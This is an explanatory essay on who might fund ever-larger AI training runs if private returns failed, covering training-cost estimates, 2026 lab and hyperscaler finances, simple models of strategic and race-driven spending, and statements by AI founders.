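# Who would pay for larger AI training runs if private returns failed: strategic, national-security and ideological funding

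## The argument that money will stop AI scaling, and what it assumes

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is produced by a training run, in which many specialised chips adjust the model step by step over weeks or months until it predicts its training data well. Engineers call the processing power used in a run compute, and measure it in chips, electrical power or FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, data and money for each generation of models. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), although data on models released since 2024 are scarce.

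This growth raises both the cost of each training run, mainly chip time, staff and electricity, and capital spending (capex) on lasting assets. These are mostly data centres and chips, which companies use for several runs and for answering customers' queries. *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024), a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, puts the infrastructure at about ten times the cost of a single run. Training the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost around $1,000 in 2017. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost over $4.6 million to train, according to an outside estimate reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). Google's Gemini Ultra cost $120 million in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about $500 million in compute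 per run for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

Many forecasters conclude that scaling will end for lack of money. Their reasoning, the economic-limit argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each generation of frontier models costs several times more to train than the one before.
2. The revenue that the models earn grows more slowly than this cost.
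3. The people and institutions that pay for training runs need a return on their money.
4. Therefore, at some point nobody pays for the next run, and scaling stops, even if the run would have produced a better model.

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that without a transformative commercial success, rising funding cannot sustain the current pace of AI scaling beyond about 2029.

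### How firm the premises are

The premise about cost is based on past growth. Martens uses an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that training costs rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year from 2016 to 2023. At that rate, a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, though Martens does not find the latter figure plausible. Costs rise steeply because performance improves roughly with the logarithm of data and compute, so developers must multiply both to get each equal improvement. Better algorithms can reduce this need. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that spending could grow more slowly than capability if algorithms became the main source of progress. So far, however, growth in the size of training runs has outweighed the savings. The cost of a computation halved every 2.1 to 2.5 years between 2016 and 2022, but total training costs still rose.

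It is much less certain that revenue must lag behind cost. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, another forum post, asked whether revenue would catch up before the capital available for AI ran out, but found too little public data to answer. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) derives how much a developer should spend on training to maximize profit. In some versions of the model, exponentially growing spending is the profitable choice, provided that training data do not run short and that either hardware or the efficiency with which models use data and parameters keeps improving exponentially. If hardware stagnates, the model implies that spending is already growing faster than is profitable. The second premise is therefore a forecast about technology and demand, and whether it is true can change from one period to the next.

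Private funding depends on the return that investors expect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that current revenue does not cover AI companies' budgets, and that investors finance most of them in expectation of future returns. Funding can therefore stop well before revenue falls, or continue for years while revenue disappoints. The need for a return also explains why private money arrives in steps. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that the second phase of Colossus, xAI's computing cluster, required nearly $10 billion in hardware. A thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, and an investor who had overestimated the returns would lose correspondingly more.

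The reply to the argument is that strategic funders would accept a lower financial return, or none, in exchange for power, security, prestige or the fulfilment of a mission. The usual candidates are governments, militaries, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and founders who believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, gains a lasting lead over everyone else. Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley's AI investment bubble bursts?* gives a journalistic version of the reply, in which technology companies would look to Washington and the Gulf monarchies for the money to continue after a crash.

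This reply contradicts only the third premise. A strategic funder does not bring in customers or make the next run cheaper, and may make it more expensive by bidding for the same chips. Scaling would still stop, but when the funder's budget ran out rather than when investors no longer expected a profit. If the cost of a run grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a funder willing to pay ten times as much as a profit-seeking investor extends the trend by about two and a half years, and one willing to pay a hundred times as much extends it by about five.

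The word "stops" in the conclusion is also too strong. If funding stops rising, developers can still buy more compute each year for the same money. The estimate in the discussion under Nesov's post is that growth in training compute would fall from about 3.55 times a year to 1.4 times, the rate at which hardware becomes cheaper. A commenter who allowed for further growth in chip production estimated about 1.55 times, and Nesov accepted something similar for the long run, with a slump in the early 2030s and a recovery afterwards. Another commenter objected that hardware becomes cheaper partly because chip companies reinvest their AI revenue in research, so a freeze in spending would slow that improvement too. Even on the gentler estimates, strategic money would have to make up the difference between slow and fast growth.

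### An economic limit and a technical limit

Scaling reaches an economic limit when the next training run would work but would not be profitable. It reaches a technical limit when developers cannot carry out the next run, or when the run yields no better model. Martens contrasts earlier "AI winters", when investment dried up because the technology had stopped progressing, with the present, when it may dry up because the returns do not justify the costs. Strategic funders can keep scaling going past an economic limit, but they can help overcome a technical one only by paying for research that might remove the obstacle.

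Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examines four possible technical constraints: electrical power, chip production, training data and latency, the delay in moving signals between and within chips. It estimates that runs of around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP are likely to be feasible by 2030. A determined funder can loosen the power and chip constraints, given some years to build power plants and chip factories. But adding chips eventually stops helping with latency, because the steps of a run must happen in sequence and each takes a minimum time. Epoch AI estimates that, on current equipment, latency limits runs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least fifteen times the size of the run it thinks feasible by 2030.

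Training data could run short before money does. Nesov expects natural text to run out at about the same time as the funding. Repeating text could help somewhat. Experiments from 2023 showed that a model learns almost as much from text repeated up to about five times as from fresh text, and still gains a little at fifteen repetitions. But those experiments used less than a trillion tokens (word fragments), and participants in the discussion doubted that the finding holds for training sets of forty trillion or more. A government that bought more chips would still face this shortage, although it might hold records that no company can use.

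In practice the line between the two limits is blurred, because returns usually shrink without vanishing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an older example: on an extrapolation of one model's pass rate in a test, a billion-dollar version would have reached about 80 percent and a trillion-dollar version only 90. The larger run works, in the sense that the score goes up, yet few customers would pay a thousand times more for ten points. A payer for whom those ten points decided something important might. (Cleverer use of existing models had already beaten both scores, which is a reason for caution about any extrapolation of this kind.)

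### Three ways for private returns to fail

Private returns, the profits that investors earn from AI companies and data centres, can fail for different reasons, and some of those reasons weaken the case for strategic funding more than others.

Competition may drive prices down even if the models are valuable. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) describes how performance differences between models shrink and developers compete aggressively on price while carrying very high costs. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, leaves open how much of the market will go to "good enough" models that customers regard as interchangeable. In this situation, users get the benefit of AI through low prices and investors lose money, but a defence ministry that wants a capable model still has the same reason to pay for it.

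Price competition among AI developers does not reduce the value of having advanced AI, but it can reduce the value of having it first. If many developers can produce nearly the same model, so can a rival state, and a lead that cost billions may last only months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that if revenue from scaling is bounded, the gap in compute between frontier models and models trained on modest budgets may also shrink.

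The strategic case is weaker if customers find little value in the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many enterprises struggle to adopt AI successfully. Martens calculates that advanced economies would need productivity growth of 3 percent a year to sustain the cost trend to 2030. The forecasts he compares differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add no more than 0.5 percent over a decade, while economists at Goldman Sachs expect nearly 10 percent. If the low forecast is right, a government would have to explain why a system that cannot do useful analysis, programming or research for a company would do it for a ministry, since most of what states want from AI is the same work.

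Two exceptions remain. First, value may arrive late because firms must reorganise around a new technology before they benefit from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found such a delay for computer software, and a patient funder could wait. Second, some capabilities matter more to states than to markets. CNAS recounts that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release after the model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. An intelligence service might pay for that ability even if ordinary businesses had no use for it.

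Finally, capital markets may close for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as a recession or a rise in interest rates. Companies that depend on investor expectations are exposed to this even when their products sell. The strategic case for funding is then strongest, since the models are valuable and the funding gap may be temporary, although a recession would also strain public budgets. The damage to scaling might also be limited. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that if the bubble burst, the compute used for 2031 models could be up to three times lower than an optimistic projection of 200 to 400 times today's level. At recent growth rates, a factor of three is a delay of about one year.

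All three failures would look similar from outside at first, with falling share prices and postponed data centres, but usage and revenue help to tell them apart. Under price competition, usage keeps rising while revenue per query falls. If customers find little value, usage stagnates. If the markets have closed, usage and revenue can both hold up while new funding disappears.

### Returns in late 2026

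None of these failures had happened by November 2026. On 19 November, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first frontier AI company to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange. It raised over $107 billion including a private placement, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up 1,300 percent from a year earlier, and adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports third-quarter revenue of about $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter, and infrastructure and computing costs of nearly $9 billion in the first half and about $5 billion in the third quarter. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would multiply by 4.7 in a year, well above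 the historical growth in training costs, so the second premise is currently false for Anthropic.

OpenAI's position is less well documented. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source for annualised revenue of $50 billion in October. OpenAI had cut the prices of its cheaper models, said usage had risen as a result, and told investors more cuts were possible. This is a mild form of the price competition described above.

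The listing is better evidence of what investors expect than of what they will earn. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The buyers in the private placement included Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, which sell chips or computing to AI developers, so part of the money may return to them as sales. Sentiment was also fragile. In early October, prospective buyers thought a fair valuation was up to $2 trillion. A company briefing on its finances lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and a 6.4 percent fall in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November lowered the valuation under discussion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. A failure at that point would have looked more like a loss of access to capital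 markets than a lack of customers.

The question about strategic funders is therefore who would pay for the next run, and for how long, if private returns failed. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, sets out a framework of plausible futures for training AI models according to who pays for it. The paper starts from a disagreement between parties who hold that governments must coordinate national and even global resources to unlock very large gains, including first-mover advantages, and others who think the private sector may well raise the money by itself. The framework is meant to help governments and companies judge when each way of funding is appropriate. It allows the payer to change, whereas the third premise of the economic-limit argument assumes that the payer stays the same.

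## The bill, and how to recognise a funder that does not need a profit

A replacement funder could pay for a single training run, the cluster of chips used for it, a whole AI laboratory (a company such as OpenAI that develops frontier models) or the construction of data centres across the industry. The most expensive of these costs about 800 times as much as the cheapest.

| What the funder pays for | Approximate cost | Basis |
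|---|---|---|
| One frontier run of 100 days | $0.9 billion to $4 billion | Cost of owning, and of renting, a cluster like Colossus |
| The cluster | $10 billion and up | Hardware for the second phase of Colossus |
| One laboratory for a year | $45 billion | OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026 |
| The whole build-out for a year | $720 billion to $740 billion | Capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 |

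### From the price of a cluster to the cost of a run

Developers seldom publish what a run costs, but the price of the cluster gives an estimate. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, spread the cost of hardware evenly over four years and assume that hardware makes up about 80 percent of the total cost of owning a cluster. The rest covers such things as electricity and buildings. For a cluster with $10 billion of hardware, about what the second phase of Colossus required, the calculation runs as follows:

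1. Four years have 1,461 days, so the hardware loses about $6.8 million of its value each day.
2. Over 100 days, the loss comes to $684 million.
3. Dividing by 0.8 to include the other costs gives about $856 million.

The result depends on how long the chips stay useful. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google assumes six years for its servers, and on that assumption the same run costs $570 million. At Berg and Ho's chip prices, and with the chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is nearly four times their figure for Grok 3, the largest model they knew of in mid-2025.

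Renting costs more than owning. SpaceX, which now owns Colossus, told investors that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and its successor, Colossus II (quoted in Willison, 2026). A hundred days at that rate cost about $4.1 billion. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment site Augment, describes the rented facility as the first Colossus alone, with more than 220,000 chips. If so, the rent is nearly five times the cost of owning the same machine. The true ratio is probably lower because SpaceX's wording covers both sites, but a tenant in 2026 clearly paid a large premium for scarce chips.

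A funder can pay $0.9 billion for a run only if somebody has already built the cluster and will use it afterwards. A hundred-day run takes up less than 7 percent of a cluster's four-year life, but a government that built a cluster for that run alone would pay the full $10 billion. That is near the bottom of the range for new projects. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of two Meta data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, at $41 billion.

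According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the cost of a leading-edge run multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a leading-edge run three years after the $0.9 billion one would cost $7 billion to $37 billion. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

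### Why a laboratory costs more than its runs

OpenAI expects its cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds its receipts, to reach $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributes these figures to people familiar with the company's finances and puts the 2026 figure roughly 80 percent above the earlier forecast. OpenAI also expects revenue to triple next year, from $35 billion to about $105 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

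A funder that pays only for the final training run depends on research that somebody else has financed. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27 percent of this served paying customers and that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. That $5.93 billion would pay for almost twelve final runs at $500 million each, the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Unless Anthropic's runs cost far more than that, most of the money went to experiments, smaller trial runs and its staff's own use of Claude. Berg and Ho mention "derisking runs", which developers carry out before a large run to find problems early.

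Cash burn is also a net figure, so a funder that steps in after private returns have failed may have to cover much more. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that in a July presentation OpenAI forecast spending $856 billion on computing and $262 billion on everything else from 2026 to 2030, against $840 billion in revenue, which leaves a burn of $278 billion. If capital markets closed while customers kept buying, a replacement funder would have to provide about that sum. If price competition halved the revenue and OpenAI kept to its plan, the gap would grow to $698 billion. If customers found little value in the models, most of the revenue would disappear, but so would the need for chips to serve them, and the funder would be left paying for research.

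These forecasts change quickly. In February, OpenAI had given investors a computing target of about $600 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The July forecast also came before the news that OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 would be much higher than planned.

Anthropic, by contrast, needs no rescue at present. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and has $131 billion in cash. But its largest computing contracts will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, and it can cancel few of them. Revenue at the third-quarter rate, about $67 billion a year, would not cover that. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds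 of billions to recoup what it has committed. A laboratory that is solvent while it grows could therefore need a large rescue as soon as its growth slows.

### The whole build-out

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, and Fitzgerald's tally of their October guidance is $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. SpaceX planned to spend another $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

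Most of this capacity is for customers. Amazon says that most of its $220 billion goes to AWS, its business that rents out computing power. But those customers include AI laboratories, and Anthropic has promised AWS at least $110 billion over ten years. Some of the equipment that cloud companies buy for customers therefore ends up training frontier models, and outsiders cannot tell how much. The rows of the table also cannot be added together, because Anthropic's rent helps pay for Amazon's data centres.

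A funder interested only in frontier models would not have to replace all $725 billion, because it could leave out chatbots for office workers and the ordinary cloud services that the four companies also sell. But that commercial spending keeps chip factories and power projects growing, so a funder that replaced only the frontier part would soon face slower growth in both.

### What a crash would change

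The market for rented chips gave a small example in November 2026 of what can happen when operators risk losing customers they had counted on. The US government began to require licences for overseas data centres that buy advanced American chips and provide substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Operators who had expected that business began looking for other customers, and Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* describes talks over thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips. The hourly rental price of a B300 fell by 7 percent, from $7.72 to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

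Prices for long contracts seem to have fallen further. *AI算力市場變天？*, from the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, attributes the largest figure, a drop of 30 to 40 percent within weeks, to one executive at a company that runs models for customers. Another executive had signed leases at up to 20 percent below the October average. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some developers had also begun to sublet servers.

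Even after this fall, an hour on a B300 cost far more than the $4.55 of a year earlier. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters, said that the price of large training clusters was still rising, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社 in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Musk sells such capacity and has an interest in saying so, but the distinction between small and large clusters is plausible, because a frontier run needs a great many chips with fast connections between them. Idle servers scattered over several countries are a poor substitute.

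In a real crash, large clusters would stand idle too. Their owners have already paid for the chips, so an owner without other tenants gains from any rent above the cost of keeping the cluster running. In the worked example, 100 days on the cluster cost about $170 million excluding hardware, $856 million including depreciation, and about $4.1 billion at May 2026 rents. Funders who could not have afforded a run during the boom could then pay for one.

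The cost also depends on when the funder steps in. If it rescues a laboratory that is still operating, it takes over contracts the laboratory signed at boom prices. If it waits for the laboratory to fail, it can rent chips at the new, lower price, but the researchers may have left by then.

Cheap chips help only until the existing stock is all in use. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American AI computing resources in one project would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five. Training compute has grown by about that factor each year, so even a buyer who acquired every idle chip in the country would gain only roughly one year of growth. The chips would also lose a quarter of their original value each year, on the assumption that they last four years.

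After that, the funder needs new chips from an industry that has lost most of its orders. If private spending collapsed, a strategic funder spending $100 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's cash burn in 2026, would replace only about a seventh of what the four large companies planned to spend that year. The money could keep one or two laboratories running, but chip makers would have no reason to build more factories. Lower prices would also hurt the firms that design the chips. The bank Mizuho estimates that a price cut of 4 to 13 percent would reduce Nvidia's earnings per share in its 2029 financial year by 6 to 18 percent, according to 财联社.

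Power plants present a similar problem with a longer delay. Plants of more than three gigawatts have taken about five years to build, though Berg and Ho expect government backing to shorten this considerably. If developers cancelled such a plant in 2027, a funder who wanted its electricity in 2030 might be unable to get it built in time at any price. A crash therefore makes the next training run cheaper but later ones harder to carry out, so a funder who wants to keep scaling has to support the suppliers as well as the laboratory.

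### Five tests for a funder

Heavy spending alone does not identify a strategic funder. Amazon's management calls AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity", but it justifies the expense with a forecast that AWS can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, so a lower forecast would weaken the case for spending.

Let *C* be the cost of a run and *R* the revenue a funder expects from it, discounted for risk and delay. A profit-seeking investor pays if *R* ≥ *C*. A strategic funder pays if *R* + *S* ≥ *C*, where *S* is the amount it would give up for its non-financial aims. Suppose a run costs $10 billion and *R* falls from $12 billion to $4 billion. The profit-seeking investor no longer pays, and the strategic funder pays only if *S* is at least $6 billion. A funder is price-insensitive when *S* is so large that ordinary changes in cost or revenue hardly affect its decision. An enthusiast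 who expects very high revenue may have an *S* of zero, and is then still a profit-seeking investor.

Five questions help to tell them apart and to judge whether the funder's willingness would matter:

1. Does the funder accept a lower expected return than others would at the same price?
2. Does it keep paying after losses?
3. Does its cash survive a market crash?
4. Who can stop it?
5. Does the money reach frontier training?

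Someone who buys shares at a valuation that others reject may just be more optimistic than they are. A grant, a loan below the market rate, or a purchase that carries no claim on profits is better evidence that a funder will accept a lower return. A company's legal form can allow its directors to give up profit, but that does not mean its shareholders are willing to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of those it affects. OpenAI's investors care about price. Dina reports that the company had scaled back its funding round to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and still had to give investors more time.

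Losses distinguish a strategic funder from an enthusiast, because bad news lowers *R* but does not change *S*. A strategic funder puts in new money after the losses are known, on terms no better for it than before. Two other kinds of payment can be mistaken for this. An existing investor may put in $1 billion to save a stake worth $5 billion, which is ordinary self-interest. A company may also keep paying because a contract requires it to, as Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon do.

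The question about cash concerns timing, because a funder whose wealth consists of technology shares becomes poorer just when others stop paying. Even the largest companies are more exposed than they were. Fitzgerald calculates that the free cash flow of the four big spenders, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion, and in the third quarter it was negative at all but Microsoft. Finance.ua notes that Alphabet and Meta planned to sell securities worth $85 billion and $95 billion respectively, so part of their spending now depends on investors continuing to provide money. Money in the bank is safer, but it does not last long at this scale. Without any revenue, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about fifteen months of its main computing contracts at their average yearly cost.

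Whether anyone can stop a funder depends on who must approve the next payment, and how often. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects the majority of the board, so outside shareholders cannot vote to end an expensive training programme. But neither the founders nor the trust can make anyone buy new shares, and SpaceX may end its contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. This control protects the spending of money the company already has. For a public funder, the answer depends on whether a legislature must renew the money every year or has committed it in advance, and whether the next government can cancel it.

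Finally, money for "AI" may not fund frontier training. A state could spend billions on power lines, chatbot licences for its civil service and a small model in the national language without funding any frontier run. At least 66 percent of Anthropic's computing bill went to training, research and internal use, so money given to a laboratory for computing goes largely to frontier work. But a data centre that rents to anyone at the market price mostly serves other customers, and building one lowers the cost of a frontier run only if the extra capacity brings down rents in general. Public money can also replace private investment that would have come anyway, so that the total does not rise.

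## Founders and investors who believe AGI is a decisive prize

Founders and their backers already pay for frontier training, and they can commit money faster than a government can. For those who see AGI as a decisive prize that will give whoever builds it first a lasting lead, an inequality can express the decision to spend.

Let *V* be the value of the prize, *C* the cost of some extra spending, and Δ*p* the amount by which that spending raises the chance of winning. The believer spends if

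Δ*p* × *V* > *C*.

If the prize is worth $20 trillion, raising the chance of winning it by one percentage point is worth $200 billion (0.01 × $20 trillion). Spending less than that to gain the point is a good bet, even though in 99 cases out of 100 the money will not change who wins.

If the $20 trillion prize is profit for shareholders, it is part of the expected revenue *R*, and the believer is only an optimistic investor. If it is the value of national security or a safer future for humanity, it is part of *S*, the sacrifice for non-financial aims, and the believer is also a strategic funder. Unlike poor sales, evidence that larger runs no longer bring AGI closer weakens both motives, because it lowers Δ*p*.

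### Rivals, copies and very large numbers

The calculation assumes that rivals' spending is fixed. Suppose two laboratories each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and one spends $200 billion to raise its chance to 51 percent. If the other does the same, both return to 50 percent and each has $200 billion less. But a laboratory that doesn't match its rival's spending drops to 49 percent, so both keep spending.

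A contest model associated with the economist Gordon Tullock gives a rough idea of how much two rival laboratories might spend on a prize worth *V*. Each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a laboratory that spends *x* against a rival's *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Another dollar raises that probability by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², and the laboratory stops spending when this gain, multiplied by *V*, falls to one dollar. If both laboratories reason the same way, each spends *V*/4. For a $20 trillion prize, each would spend $5 trillion and have a 50% chance of winning, the same chance as if each had spent $1 billion.

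Nobody spends anything close to $5 trillion. OpenAI's July plan comes to about $1.1 trillion over five years, including staff and all other costs. Perhaps its leaders value the prize at less than $20 trillion, or doubt that more money would greatly improve their chance of winning it. But even if they believe that spending $5 trillion is justified, they still have to raise the money from other people.

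The prize may also be smaller than $20 trillion, which is the present value of $1 trillion a year forever at a 5 percent discount rate. If rivals catch up after six months, the winner collects only $0.5 trillion, and each percentage point added to the chance of winning is worth $5 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). On that evidence, the six-month estimate is closer to the truth, at least for competition between companies.

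Believers reply that if AI systems build their own successors, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody can close it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan to complete this process, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. But Amodei made his remark about the short distance between companies in November, after the acceleration he describes had begun, so the leading companies seem to be speeding up together so far. That could change if one of them automated its research much sooner than the others, which nobody has yet observed.

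Finally, a large enough *V* can justify any expense. If *V* is $20 trillion, spending $200 billion breaks even when it raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. If *V* is $2,000 trillion, a hundredth of a point is enough, and no one can tell whether a training run changes the odds by that much. If faster development also raises the chance of a catastrophe by Δ*q*, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, the condition becomes Δ*p* × *V* − Δ*q* × *L* > *C*. When *L* is as large as *V*, one extra point of catastrophic risk cancels one extra point of winning, so a founder who believes the stakes are enormous can end up spending less.

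### What the founders have said

The best-known statement comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta. In September 2025 he told the journalist Alex Heath that AI might well be a bubble, as Molla reports in *Zuckerberg*. He said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. In the longer extract in Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*, he explains that a slow company would be "out of position" on the most important technology for new products and value creation.

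A cautious investor could say this too, even though it sounds price-insensitive. Zuckerberg's 342.4 million shares are 13.4 percent of Meta, so at the late October 2026 price of about $649 a share, the whole company was worth roughly $1.7 trillion. If missing superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) would destroy that value, spending $200 billion pays off if it lowers the chance of missing it by at least 12 percentage points. This reasoning requires only a business worth protecting, not a lasting lead over the rest of the world. Zuckerberg argued against a single winner in an August 2026 essay, warning that if control of superintelligence became too concentrated, the outcome would be worse for everyone else (Fortune, 2026). That is a reason not to be left behind, but also a reason to distribute the technology widely, which would shrink the winner's prize.

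Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, went further in a 2024 talk at Stanford University, saying he did not care whether the company burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it eventually created more value for society than it spent and could find a way to pay its bills. The first condition is close to the definition of a strategic funder, since value for society need not reach the shareholders. By adding the second, he acknowledged that someone else must supply the cash.

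Amodei sees the contest as mainly between political systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Quartz, in an earlier essay he compared advanced AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". On this view the prize goes to a group of countries, and Anthropic's shareholders would receive only a small part of it. Governments reason the same way. Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

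Elon Musk has also described the race mainly as one between states. In 2017 he wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models, and he founded xAI the same month. Masayoshi Son, whose Japanese investment group SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest backers, told shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence.

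Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, wants AGI but doesn't expect a lasting prize for being first. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, he said that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, financed the laboratory at the time. He also said that keeping a disruptive technology secret protects its owner only briefly. DeepSeek accordingly publishes its models for anyone to use, which would make little sense if it aimed to keep a decisive lead.

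The most extreme remark is attributed to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in 2024 that Page had told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. This is hearsay, so it is weak evidence of what Page would do. It is even weaker evidence of what Google's parent company, Alphabet, would do, because Page had stopped running it in 2019, though he and his co-founder Sergey Brin still held a majority of its votes.

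Some backers invest in several competing laboratories. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This is a sensible way to invest in an industry whose leader may change, but it does not help any one laboratory beat the others.

### What they did when the news was bad

In 2026, Meta kept raising its spending although its shareholders were nervous. Its shares fell by about 9, 8 and 7 percent after three successive earnings reports (finanzen.at, *Meta Stock Has Dropped the Day After 3 Straight Earnings Reports*, 2026). Third-quarter capital spending rose to $34.9 billion from $19.4 billion a year earlier, while free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion (Gerut, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026). Meta nevertheless raised the bottom of its spending forecast for the year from $130 billion to $135 billion.

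But this was an easy test because the business was doing well. Revenue grew by 26 percent, and operating income would have been $22.9 billion without the cost of a legal settlement. Investors disliked the expense, but the shares were down only about 3 percent for the year.

Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality. He cut more than 20,000 jobs over that winter and the following spring, and capital spending fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. Yet he let Reality Labs, the virtual-reality division, lose about $16 billion in 2023, up from nearly $14 billion the year before. He protected the project he believed in at the expense of the rest of the company. His conviction survived the crash in the share price, but in October 2026 Meta said it would move investment from Reality Labs to AI, which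 had become the more attractive project.

If Zuckerberg treated AI in the same way, he might keep research teams through a crash but stop building data centres. That would protect frontier work for a time, but the next, larger training run needs the new data centres.

Son's record is mixed evidence of whether he would keep funding AI despite losses. After SoftBank's technology investments lost heavily in 2022, he cut new commitments to about $0.6 billion in the April to June quarter, compared with more than $20 billion a year earlier, which shows how quickly he can stop investing when his portfolio loses value. In 2025 he sold SoftBank's remaining Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. He later said that he had not wanted to sell, but the sale shows that he ranked OpenAI above a very profitable alternative.

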